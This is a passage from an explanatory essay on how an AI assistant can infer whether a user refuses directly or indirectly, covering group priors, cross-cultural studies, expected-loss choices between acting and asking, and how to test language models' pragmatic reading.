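An assistant needs the right level of confidence as well as accuracy. The language models' guesses varied less than people's. The RSA layers brought the variation closer to people's when the models answered immediately, but didn't help when the models reasoned step by step first.

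Both systems model a generic speaker and learn nothing about the individual. A builder could adapt them by describing the direct and indirect conventions to a language model, asking how likely each speaker would be to write a given reply, and using the answers in the joint-inference equation. This would cover replies missing from any table, but small errors would compound. Suppose direct and indirect speakers use a phrase equally often, but the language model estimates that indirect speakers use it 1.5 times as often. After ten uses, the assistant's odds that the speaker is indirect would go from even to about 58 to 1. Comparing the model's estimates with users' real replies to anchor items would help catch such errors.

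### The cost of considering many conventions

The number of possible conventions grows quickly with each thing the listener is uncertain about. If a speaker has ten phrases and each could have three meanings, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible lexicons. Adding five possible social weights and three rhetorical strategies brings the total to 885,735 combinations. For each one, the listener has to work out how the speaker would choose among her phrases.

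Researchers usually approximate the result by sampling, which is slow too. To simulate what a listener learned from 20 clips, Schuster and Degen ran two long random searches through the possible settings and kept 10,000 samples from each. Each simulation took so much computation that they could try only a few hundred combinations of the constants that control how readily the listener adapts. The two fixed reply tables avoid this computation by ruling out almost every convention in advance.

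An assistant learns slowly from a speaker who seldom gives a revealing reply, and more computing power doesn't help. If an indirect speaker wants half of the assistant's proposals, about seven replies will typically raise the odds that she is indirect from even to 20 to 1. If she wants 95 percent of them, the same change takes about 35 replies, even if the assistant knows that percentage. An assistant that gets better at proposing what she wants therefore takes longer to learn how she refuses.

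The assistant also has to interpret her hints differently. With a user who wants 95 percent of the proposals, "it might be difficult" is evidence that she is direct, because the direct speaker says it 20 percent of the time and the indirect one less than 9 percent. An assistant that treated every mention of a difficulty as a sign of indirectness would wrongly become more confident that she is indirect.

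## Starting from the group or from the individual

An assistant reading a new user's first reply has no earlier replies to show which convention she follows. Most of the examples so far have started from even odds, but an assistant that has worked with a hundred of her colleagues knows how they refuse. It could use this as a group prior, a starting belief about her convention taken from a group she belongs to, but it would then misjudge some people because of how their colleagues talk. The builder has to decide how much weight to give the group prior and how quickly her own replies should replace it.

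### A belief about everyone and a belief about each person

Robert Hawkins and colleagues model how people handle this problem in *From partners to populations*, which extends an earlier short paper, *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020). A listener in their model has a belief about the whole community, Θ, and a belief about the word meanings φₖ that each partner k uses. After some conversation Dₖ with that partner, the listener updates both:

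P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first factor is how well a set of meanings explains what the partner said and did, which Hawkins and colleagues calculate with RSA. The second is how common those meanings would be in a community like Θ, and the third is the listener's earlier belief about the community.

We can replace the word meanings with the direct and indirect conventions from the reply table, and let Θ be the share of indirect speakers in a company. Suppose the assistant considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that its first user is indirect is then 0.50. If the assistant then learns for certain that she is indirect, the probability for the second user starts at 0.67, because an indirect first user is more likely in a company with many indirect speakers. If she has only said "it might be difficult" once, her probability of being indirect is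 0.68, and the second user's starts at 0.56.

Evidence about the group also changes the estimate for an individual. If three of her colleagues then turn out to be indirect, the probability that she is indirect rises from 0.68 to 0.89, even though she has said nothing more.

How much one person's habits should count in interpreting the next person depends on how alike the assistant expects people to be. If it expects nearly everyone in a company to refuse in the same way, then after one indirect speaker it might put the probability that the next user is indirect at 0.92. If it expects an even mix of direct and indirect speakers in almost every company, it might put that probability at 0.52. (These figures come from beta distributions with both parameters at 0.1 and at 10, respectively.) The assistant also has to learn how alike people are, and it can't do so from one user.

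Statisticians call this approach partial pooling. Under complete pooling, the listener applies a single belief to every partner. With no pooling, the listener keeps a separate belief for each partner and applies nothing learned from earlier partners to a new one.

### How much people carry over to a new partner

People describing unfamiliar shapes to the same partner soon shorten "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "martini". In a 1992 experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark, speakers went back to long descriptions when a newcomer replaced their partner after six rounds. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2010) had people in groups of eight draw concepts for one another. At first they started afresh with each new partner, but gradually they began with the drawings they had settled on before. That study had only four groups.

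Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger version with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three members in turn, using a chat box to describe four abstract shapes. Each pair went through the shapes four times, swapping roles after each round, and always learned whether the listener had chosen correctly.

The researchers analysed the logarithm of the number of words. Descriptions became about 17 percent shorter with each round, then about 54 percent longer when the partner changed. But the first descriptions for each new partner were about 18 percent shorter than the first descriptions for the previous partner. By these estimates, roughly a quarter to a third of the shortening remained after a change of partner.

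Of the three models, only partial pooling predicted all of these effects. Complete pooling predicts no return to longer descriptions, and no pooling predicts a full-length description for every new partner. No pooling is harder to reject because, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, people may simply have become better at describing shapes. Their best reply is that general practice wouldn't explain why members of a group came to use similar words even when they weren't playing together, while different groups settled on different words.

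In another experiment, they tested whether people's needs shape their conventions by having 127 pairs communicate with invented words. Pairs that always had to tell similar shades or patterns apart used 8.3 different words per round on average, compared with 5.5 for pairs that never had to. A user might likewise stop distinguishing "not on Friday" from "not at all" if her assistant drops the plan either way.

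These experiments concern names for shapes, and the players found out after every turn what the speaker had meant. An assistant learning how someone refuses rarely gets such clear feedback, so it may need replies from more people, and more replies from each person, before it can generalise safely.

### What a group prior changes

The reply table shows what a group prior does to the interpretation of a single reply. Suppose each user wants half of the proposals, and the assistant knows what share of her group is indirect. The table gives the probability that she is indirect:

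| Her replies so far | 10% of her group is indirect | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One "no" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| One "it might be difficult" | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Two "it might be difficult" | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Three "it might be difficult" | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If someone in the mostly indirect group says a plain "no", the assistant's estimate of the probability that she is indirect falls from 0.90 to 0.36, because direct speakers say "no" 16 times as often as indirect speakers. Someone in the mostly direct group has to mention a difficulty three times before that estimate rises above 0.5, because each mention only about doubles the odds.

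The group prior matters only if it changes what the assistant does. After a speaker says "it might be difficult" once, the probability of a refusal is 0.58 in the mostly direct group and 0.92 in the mostly indirect one. An assistant that ignores the groups and starts from even odds estimates 0.80 for both. If the assistant acts on the more likely answer, it drops the plan under all of these estimates, so the group prior makes no difference.

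Now suppose that dropping a meeting she wants is a loss of 2, and pursuing one she doesn't want is a loss of 1. The assistant should drop the meeting only when the probability that she is refusing is above two-thirds. With the group prior, it pursues the meeting in the mostly direct group and drops it in the other. Without the prior, it drops the meeting in both, and the average loss per hint from the mostly direct group is 0.83 instead of 0.58.

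A group prior also makes people who differ from most of their group wait longer to be understood. An indirect speaker in the mostly direct group typically needs to give about twelve replies, instead of seven, before the odds that she is indirect reach 20 to 1. A direct speaker in the mostly indirect group needs about six, instead of about four, before the odds that she is direct reach the same level. The delay is longer for the indirect speaker because few of her replies are decisive.

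Her own replies will eventually outweigh the prior if the assistant remembers them. Hawkins and colleagues let old evidence fade because people change, and in most of their simulations each observation lost a fifth of its weight with every later one. (Their printed formula puts the weight outside the probability, where it would cancel out, but it has to multiply the logarithm.) At that rate, all her past replies together never count for more than five new ones. Five replies from an indirect speaker multiply the odds by about 8 on average, which isn't enough to overcome a prior of 9 to 1 against. The assistant would stay around even odds however long she used it. If a builder wants old replies to fade, the assistant's estimate should drift back towards what it has learned about her, not towards the prior for her group.

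### Codenames players from different backgrounds

For real groups, we don't know the percentages in advance. In *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) collected data on whether a person's background helps predict how they interpret a hint. In Codenames Duet, two players share a board of 25 words. Only the clue giver knows which nine words are goals and which three end the game. The clue giver gives a one-word clue for one or more of the goals, and the guesser picks the words they think it refers to.

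The researchers recorded 794 games, with 7,703 turns by 153 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They chose board words with several meanings so that players could interpret them differently. For example, one clue giver said "slip" to get the guesser to choose "fall" and "drop", but the guesser thought of a slip of paper and chose "receipt" and "check".

Shaikh and colleagues then trained language models to predict the players' choices, with and without background information. Including both players' ages, countries of origin and whether English was their native language raised the best model's score for predicting guesses from 65.0 to 67.3 out of 100. But the same three facts made it harder to predict whether the guesser would find the intended word. Three models' scores on that task fell from 0.57 out of 1 to between 0.52 and 0.55. A longer demographic survey raised the scores to between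 0.59 and 0.63, and a personality questionnaire produced the highest score, 0.67.

Part of the gain in predicting guesses may have come from recognising individuals. The researchers made sure that no clue giver's turns appeared in both the training and the test data, but they describe no such precaution for guessers. Exact age, country and native language together could often identify one person among 153.

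White, Pandey and Pan (2024), in *Communicate to Play*, used the same games to train a separate model of the guesser for each group. Each model represents words as lists of numbers and picks the board word closest to the clue. The table shows how often these models matched people's guesses when they had learned from the same group and when they had learned from the other players:

| Guessers | Trained on the same group | Trained on other players |
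|---|---|---|
| High school or associate degree | 58.0% | 51.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 60.6% | 56.1% |
| Graduate degree | 59.9% | 50.7% |
| United States | 61.5% | 56.1% |
| Other countries | 59.2% | 55.4% |
| Catholic | 60.4% | 54.4% |
| Not Catholic | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Under 30 | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Over 30 | 59.8% | 60.4% |

If a label marks a real difference, each group's own model should predict that group best. This was true for education and country but not for age. Religion helped only with Catholics, which may be due to chance in the sample. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures.

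Even the useful labels helped little. A single model trained on everyone matched 60.5 percent of all guesses, about the same share as the separate models matched for their own groups. Splitting the data by group made it more relevant but left less for each model to learn from. A hierarchical model could avoid some of that loss by learning from everyone and adjusting for each group.

### Choosing a listener model during play

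White and colleagues built a clue giver that tries to work out which group its partner resembles. They call the method RSA+C3, for Rational Speech Acts for Cross-Cultural Communication. The program keeps one guesser model per group and, after every guess, updates a score for each:

new score = β × old score + (1 − β) × P(guess | clue, group)

It then chooses its next clue to suit the group with the highest score. Here β controls how slowly the score changes.

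A running average like this can give a different answer from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a user says "no" to the first proposal and "it might be difficult" to the next two. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.22 that she is indirect, because an indirect speaker would hardly ever say "no". If the two conventions start with equal scores, the running average favours the indirect one for any β between 0 and 1, because it treats the "no" as one poor result among three. The average also doesn't measure how sure the program should be, so a builder who wants to use the method for refusals should replace it with Bayes' rule.

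In the interactive tests, the "cultures" were levels of education and every player was a program. One guesser was a model trained on data from people with a high school or associate degree. An RSA+C3 clue giver that had both a graduate model and a bachelor's model won more games with this guesser than ordinary RSA clue givers that had only one of the two. The other guesser was Llama 2, an openly available language model with no assigned education level. RSA+C3 won most often with Llama 2 when the clue giver could choose among all three levels.

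The winning program didn't have to identify its partner's real group in either test. The high school model wasn't among its options in the first, and Llama 2 didn't belong to any group in the second. The tests therefore suggest that switching between several imperfect models can help with an unfamiliar partner. They don't show that the program can find the right group, or that people would notice an improvement.

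### Groups based on behaviour

Work on personalised reward models, which predict an individual user's preferences, has moved towards groups that the system finds itself. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes two earlier methods. One adapted a language model to a named group using a small amount of data, and the other inferred a hidden description of each user from a few comparisons, without any identity data.

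Several recent systems base their initial assumptions about a new user on what they learned from earlier users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a version that learns a set of user types from the population and, after each answer, updates the probability that the new user belongs to each type. Instead of using types, the method in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) initially treats the new user as equally likely to resemble each earlier user, then reweights the earlier users as the new user chooses between pairs of screens. Neither method requires information about where the new user comes from.

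Some newcomers won't resemble any known type. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) allows for this by adding a broad component to the mixture of known types, so that unusual preferences always have some probability. An assistant with only the two fixed reply tables lacks this safeguard.

The builder also has to decide how strongly the group should pull. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which covers image generation, writes each user's reward weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation. The method keeps the deviation small until the user's choices justify a larger one, which helps most when she has made only a few. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) gives the prior a fixed strength κ, so that a large group has no more influence on a newcomer than a small one. For the share of refusals in which a user says "it might be difficult",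 the same idea gives:

estimate = (κ × group share + her count) / (κ + her refusals)

Suppose the group share is 0.80, and she has used the phrase in one of ten known refusals. The estimate is 0.22 if κ is 2. If κ is 50, it is 0.68, so the assistant still expects her to use the phrase in most refusals, as her group does.

*CARD* (2026) groups people by their writing history and trains a small addition to the language model for each group, as a starting point for users with little data. This avoids demographic labels, but the method can't place a user with no history in a group.

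These systems all put the prior on what people want. A builder could use the same methods to set a prior on how people reply, but would need data from earlier users whose conventions the assistant had already worked out, for example from anchor items.

### Nationality, language and earlier replies

Other recent studies tested whether demographic labels predict individual judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on five tasks where people's ratings of texts differ. Adding the raters' demographic details improved the predictions, but mainly because the models learned how particular raters behaved. They learned little about how demographics relate to ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), demographic information reduced the accuracy of predictions about which AI responses people would reward.

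Personal data did little better in that study. With a median of six conversations per person, it improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved accuracy by 1.11 points. A builder should therefore start with an accurate general speaker model and check that any adjustment for the group or the individual improves on it.

*CommunityBench* (2026) makes a stronger case for starting from groups. It proposes treating a person as the intersection of several communities, and reports that a model trained on community preferences simulated people more accurately than one that was only told their demographics. But the two models differed in training as well as in the information they had about the person, so the comparison doesn't show how much the groups themselves contributed.

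The reply table gives a rough idea of what nationality is worth. Return to the two countries whose average indirectness differs by half a standard deviation, and call everyone above the midpoint between the averages indirect. About 60 percent of people in one country are then indirect and 40 percent in the other. The table shows how each piece of evidence changes the odds that a user is indirect, if she wants half of the proposals:

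| Evidence | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| She comes from the more indirect country | × 1.5 |
| She says "yes" | × 1.4 |
| She says "it might be difficult" | × 2.1 |
| She says "no" | ÷ 16 |

With these invented figures, nationality gives about as much evidence as one "yes" and less than one "it might be difficult". Even that much evidence depends on a measured difference in how people in the two countries refuse, which the usual rankings of high-context and low-context countries don't provide.

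The language a person writes in is a less direct cue, because people can carry their way of refusing from one language into another. It is more useful for comparing one person's habits across languages. If a user writes in both Japanese and English, for example, the assistant can check whether she refuses differently in each.

Her earlier replies are the best evidence about her, but they come from particular settings. Li and colleagues' Reddit model could weigh 19 qualities, including directness and politeness. Forums built around conflict rewarded directness, and support forums rewarded empathy. The same person can post in both kinds of forum, so a forum is as much a setting as a group of people.

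An assistant can handle this by adding a level between the person and the single conversation. Hawkins and colleagues note that their model could include sub-communities, which might explain how people switch between ways of speaking. The assistant would then treat how a user talks to her team as some evidence of how she talks to her manager. Suppose people use the same convention with both 80 percent of the time. If the assistant knows she is direct with her team, it should start with a 0.20 probability that she is indirect when her manager is in the thread. If she writes "it might be difficult" in that thread, the probability rises to 0.35, and a second such remark raises it to 0.53.

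### Is a group prior a stereotype?

Defenders of group priors can point out that ignoring groups isn't neutral. Suppose 80 percent of an assistant's users belong to a group in which 10 percent are indirect, and the rest to a group in which 90 percent are. Overall, 26 percent are indirect. If the assistant starts from that figure for everyone, then when a member of the smaller group first says "it might be difficult", it assigns a probability of 0.69 to a refusal. The right figure for that group is 0.92, and the estimate is too low because the common starting point mostly reflects the larger group's habits.

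The objection to a group prior is that it shifts the errors onto people who don't talk like their group. The indirect speaker needs twelve replies instead of seven because her colleagues are direct. Her replies may soon correct the mistake, unless the assistant's behaviour prevents this. If the assistant mistakes a direct speaker's hints for refusals, for example, it will drop each plan at once and never see her accept a solution. The builder can reduce this risk by keeping the prior weak and by occasionally following up on a hint when a mistake would do little harm.

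Labels can also be wrong, and a model can rely on them enough that wrong ones make it less accurate, even if correct ones don't detectably help. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) shows this in a different field, predicting where people will go next. Giving a language model people's true demographic details did not detectably improve its predictions, even when it had no record of their movements. But replacing those details with another person's cut its accuracy from 20.4 to 15.0 percent.

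A system that uses Bayes' rule can allow for wrong group labels. If a quarter of the people labelled as members of the mostly indirect group really belong to the mostly direct one, the system should start with a probability of 0.70, instead of 0.90, that a newcomer with that label is indirect. After she says "no" once, that probability falls to 0.13 instead of 0.36.

Many systems infer the label without asking. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalisation" for cases where a language model infers a user's background from her prompts and adapts its answers. It cites studies in which models that inferred race, gender, age, income or disability gave answers shaped by stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) notes that a user can't tell whether the model has inferred her identity, whether the inference was right, or whether the model used it.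 The paper accepts that such adaptation can benefit users, but argues that it shouldn't rest on stereotypical associations alone. It recommends that models tell users about these inferences and let them control how they are used.

Disclosure addresses the complaint about secrecy, but a user may still object to being treated according to her nationality, even when the guess about her is accurate. Shaikh et al. and White et al. both warn that models like theirs can pick up stereotypes, although they studied only a word game.

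For refusals, a builder can at least limit what the group is allowed to influence:

P(preference, convention | reply, context, group) ∝ P(preference | context) × P(convention | group) × P(reply | preference, context, convention)

In this version of the joint-inference formula, the group changes the assistant's starting belief about how she refuses, but not about what she wants. A language model that is just given her nationality in its prompt doesn't separate the two, so it may change its guesses about her refusals, her taste in restaurants and her politics all at once.

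An assistant has the most reason to use a group prior when it has observed replies from that group, such as people in the same company answering the same kind of proposal, and when a first mistake would have serious consequences. It has the least reason to use one when it has guessed a nationality from a name or a turn of phrase, because the guess may be wrong, and even a correct one may be less informative than a single reply from the person.

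## Choosing what to do while the convention is uncertain

When the person says "it might be difficult", the assistant can estimate how likely she is to be refusing, but it still has to do something about Friday. It can move the meeting, drop the idea or ask her.

### Book, drop or ask

Suppose that booking a meeting she doesn't want does 10 units of harm, because other people will rearrange their day around it. Failing to make a move she wants does 4 units, and asking her a question does 1. All three figures are invented.

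If 10 percent of people in her group are indirect, the probability of a refusal is 0.584, according to the reply table. The expected loss is 10 × 0.584 = 5.84 for booking, 4 × 0.416 = 1.66 for dropping the idea, and 1 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the group is evenly split between the two conventions, the probability of a refusal is 0.80. The expected loss for dropping the idea is then 4 × 0.20 = 0.80, which is less than the loss for asking, so the assistant should drop it without asking.

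In 2000, Paek and Horvitz treated the choice between acting and asking as an expected-utility problem, according to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026). In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) describe this choice in terms of expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is expected to do than acting on full information. Here the expected regret is the loss from dropping, 1.66 or 0.80, and no question is worth more than that.

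*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives the general condition under which a robot that follows instructions should ask a clarifying question. Asking is best when the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision after the answer is lower than the expected cost of acting now. Derner models the user's reply as always making an ambiguous instruction clear, but an indirect speaker's reply may leave it ambiguous.

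### When the answer is a polite "yes"

Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you like me to move it to Friday?" An unwilling indirect speaker says "yes" 15 percent of the time, and the assistant understands every other answer correctly. In the mostly direct group, the probability that the person is both indirect and unwilling is 0.18 after her hint. False acceptances add 10 × 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.27, which brings the expected loss from asking to 1.27, still less than the loss from dropping. In the evenly split group, that probability is 0.64, and the expected loss from asking is 1.96.

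In the evenly split group, asking her doesn't help, because the assistant should drop the meeting whatever she answers. Even after a "yes", there is a 32 percent chance that she is unwilling, and given how bad each kind of mistake would be, the assistant should book only if that chance is below 29 percent.

She may also answer with another hint. If people answer the follow-up question according to the whole reply table, asking leads to a loss of 1.60 in the mostly direct group, barely less than dropping the proposal. A builder therefore needs to estimate how people answer the follow-up question as well as how they reply to the original proposal.

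### Making the change easy to undo

The assistant could also leave the meeting on Thursday and put a tentative hold on Friday. Suppose a hold carries a loss of 0.5. If the hold lapses unless she confirms it, suppose that people who want the move forget to confirm one time in five, and people who don't want it never confirm. If the hold instead takes effect unless she cancels it, suppose that indirect speakers who don't want the move cancel half the time, and direct speakers who don't want it always cancel.

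| Action | Expected cost, 10% indirect | Expected cost, 50% indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Book the meeting | 5.84 | 8.00 |
| Drop the idea | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Ask, if everyone answers truthfully | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask and act on the answer, with 15% false acceptances | 1.27 | 1.96 |
| Hold that lapses unless she confirms | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Hold that takes effect unless she cancels | 1.40 | 3.70 |

Both holds are reversible, but only the one that lapses unless confirmed lets an indirect speaker refuse by doing nothing. If she politely confirmed 15 percent of the holds she didn't want, the loss from this option in the evenly split group would rise to 1.62. She may also find silence rude. In the recordings that Rossi and colleagues analysed, people put 73 of 75 refusals into words. The assistant should therefore tell her that she doesn't need to reply.

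*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people working on a task seldom asked about ambiguous wording. When they did ask a question, it was usually after acting, to check that they had done the right thing.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that takes later corrections into account. When users could correct an answer after seeing it, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The competing methods needed more of both. But the simulated users were supposed to object whenever an answer missed what they wanted. A real user who finds objecting awkward might thank the assistant and fix the problem herself, and then the assistant would learn nothing from acting first.

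### When language models should ask

Left to themselves, language models tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead have the model estimate what each possible question is worth:

value of question = Σ P(answer | question) × V(belief after the answer) − V(belief now)

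V is the expected utility of the best action under a given belief, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The model asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the utility lost by asking. Across tasks that included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Dong and colleagues predict an answer by asking the language model what a user with a given preference would say. Their formula has no term for the user's convention, so the model may predict a truthful answer from someone who says "yes" only to be polite. They also restrict the system to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, and a polite user can easily answer a yes-or-no question falsely. A builder could add the convention by averaging over both speakers in the reply table,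 as in the calculation above.

REVOIR also weighs the value of a question against the downside of asking it. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests too, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave trials with real people for later work.

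More reasoning doesn't reliably help a model choose what to do when the convention is uncertain. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning models, the models generally asked fewer questions, and their answers did not consistently improve. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* found that reasoning-oriented models asked more often than other models. The two studies used different tasks, so a builder should measure how often a particular model asks before relying on its judgement about when to ask.

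Tsvilodub and colleagues tested how people choose between acting on a request and asking about it. In one experiment, 120 participants read requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act or to ask. The rating for asking was about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but further uncertainty had no clear effect. Making mistakes more serious, for example by having the participant break down a door with a sledgehammer, raised the rating by only about 4 points. These are ratings of imagined behaviour, and the people in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* rarely asked in practice. An assistant that copied the ratings would probably ask too many questions when little is at stake.

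### Questions that are easy to refuse

In the mostly direct group, asking is better than dropping if unwilling indirect speakers give a false "yes" less than 37 percent of the time. That rate can be much higher when a person makes the request. In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) had an experimenter ask participants to unlock their phones and hand them over, which most people say they would rather not do. Some participants were told that they could refuse, and others were told how to, for example by saying "I'd rather not".

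| | Told they may refuse | Told what to say |
|---|---|---|
| First study (174 people): felt free to refuse, from 1 to 7 | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| First study: handed over the phone | 80% | 70% |
| Second study (323 people): felt free to refuse, from 1 to 7 | 4.51 | 4.83 |
| Second study: handed over the phone | 83% | 78% |

Having the words to refuse made people feel freer, but neither drop in compliance was statistically significant. This only partly helps an assistant, which needs unwilling people to refuse as well as feel able to. Schlund and colleagues also cite research in which adding "you are free to say no" tended to increase compliance, so that reassurance could backfire. A button labelled "Keep Thursday" gives the user the words with almost no effort, and refusing a machine in writing is probably easier than refusing a person who is holding out a basket for your phone.

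The assistant could also offer alternatives, such as "Thursday at ten or Friday at ten?", so that neither answer is a refusal. *Response Effects in Polite Cultures* (Javeline, 1999) reports six experiments on question wording in a survey of 1,986 adults in Kazakhstan. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked, affected the whole sample, but ethnic Kazakhs more than ethnic Russians. Javeline concluded that balanced questions with a forced choice measure attitudes better.

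Changing the format may not remove the bias for everyone, though. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that people who saw themselves as similar to others agreed too readily on ordinary rating scales. When respondents instead compared themselves with descriptions of other people, the bias was strongest among those who saw themselves as self-reliant but connected to others. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* puts habitual yea-sayers at roughly 10 percent of survey respondents, but that figure doesn't measure how often any one of them gives a false "yes".

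The assistant can also spare her from saying "no" by asking her to rank Thursday, Friday and Monday. It can learn more from a ranking, which has six possible orders, than from a choice between two days. But ranking takes more effort, and she may put Friday second even though she can't make it, so the list needs a "none of these" option. Two alternatives are usually enough for a single meeting. A ranking is more worthwhile when the assistant can reuse the answer for later meetings.

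Finally, the assistant can offer her a reason to decline: "Friday looks busy. Shall I leave it on Thursday?" An unwilling person can then refuse by saying "yes". A willing person may also say "yes" out of politeness, but that mistake costs 4 instead of 10, and few people who hint at a difficulty are both indirect and willing. If 15 percent of those few falsely agree, asking this way costs 1.01 in the mostly direct group and 1.02 in the evenly split one, compared with 1.27 and 1.96 for the original question. The script in Schlund and colleagues' experiments didn't offer a reason, so whether one would help is still unknown.

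### Teaching people the system's convention

A designer can also ask people to adopt the convention the system already assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared pairs of routes for a delivery vehicle. They first taught everyone the scoring rules, so participants had the same preference and differed only in how they expressed it.

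Under one convention, called partial return, people choose the route that has collected more points so far. Under the other, called regret, they choose the route with better decisions. Winning a lottery beats losing one, for example, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision. The researchers tried to move people towards each convention in several ways:

| Method | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
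|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score for each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game, test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the scores isn't practical, because the system would have to know the preference it is trying to learn. Changing the question is much easier. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Most of the methods also helped the system learn a better reward function. Training people towards partial return in the same game was an exception. Their answers fit the model better, but the system learned less from them.

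The groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual answers, so a few unusual participants could account for some of the differences. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third convention significantly moved people towards regret.

Training also takes effort. People who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble focusing than those who learned partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue. That effort may be acceptable for a paid annotator, but not for someone who only wants to move a meeting. The people whose habits differ most from the system's would have the most to learn. The indirect speaker, for example, would have to learn to write a plain "no", which she considers rude.

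### Showing people what the system has inferred

If the assistant shows its conclusions, the user can correct them without changing how she talks. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first identified ten qualities that might matter in each domain, such as emotional depth in films. Each participant then made 20 choices. After each choice, some saw three inferences about their taste, which they could affirm, remove, or change on a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

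The table shows how much these corrections improved predictions of participants' other choices, in percentage points:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. But participants who affirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, even though the predictions were no better. A builder therefore can't test such a feature just by asking users whether their profile looks right. Politeness may also have affected the corrections themselves, since affirming a statement means saying "yes" to it. The experiment doesn't show whether it did, because affirming worked better than choosing a level for the dilemmas but worse for the films.

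The sessions in which people checked sixty inferences, which also included practice and evaluation, took a median of 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films. Few people would do that much checking for their calendar, so an assistant should show an inference only when correcting it would change what the assistant does.

Asking a person about her convention once could help the assistant interpret many later hints. The assistant might write, "When you say something might be difficult, I usually drop it. Would you rather I looked for a solution?" In the evenly split group, a person who has just hinted at a difficulty is direct with probability 0.32. If she is direct, knowing this lets the assistant ask about each hint, at a loss of 1, instead of dropping the plan, at an average loss of 2. If she is indirect, it should keep dropping the plan. Knowing her convention therefore saves an expected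 0.32 per hint. If the question about her convention has a loss of 1 and she answers truthfully, the expected savings exceed that loss by the fourth hint, unless her other replies reveal her convention sooner. Since she may misdescribe her habit, the assistant should keep checking her answer against what she later accepts and cancels.

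## Testing whether a language model reads its speaker correctly

A user's later behaviour shows only gradually whether an assistant has interpreted her correctly. A developer deciding whether to release the assistant needs to know this sooner, as well as how accurately it will interpret new users.

Many published tests measure something slightly different from whether a language model can infer what a speaker wants. A model can know that Persian speakers often decline an offer before accepting it, and even do so itself, yet be unable to tell whether a guest who has just declined tea would like some. Testers can use a quiz to check whether the model knows the norm and a role-play to check whether it produces it. To test whether it can infer the guest's wish, they need a guest who either wants tea or doesn't, and they have to know which.

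The difference is clearest when a norm requires the same behaviour whatever the person wants. In one role-play from *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), a guest is full, but the host has repeatedly offered chocolate and now won't accept a refusal. The correct response is for the guest to accept out of respect, even without intending to eat it. A model that accepts has shown that it can play the guest correctly, but not that it could, as the host, work out that a guest who accepted is full.

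*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese test of the same kind. The model has to complete a refusal, and the wrong options include refusals that are grammatical but too direct. A model could pass this test and still read a user's unfinished "since I'm busy that day" as a scheduling detail instead of a refusal.

### Making the same words mean different things

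A sound test includes both speakers from the scheduling example, and gives each of them some moves she wants and some she doesn't:

| | She wants the move | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct speaker | "It might be difficult" | "No" |
| Indirect speaker | "Let me see what I can do" | "It might be difficult" |

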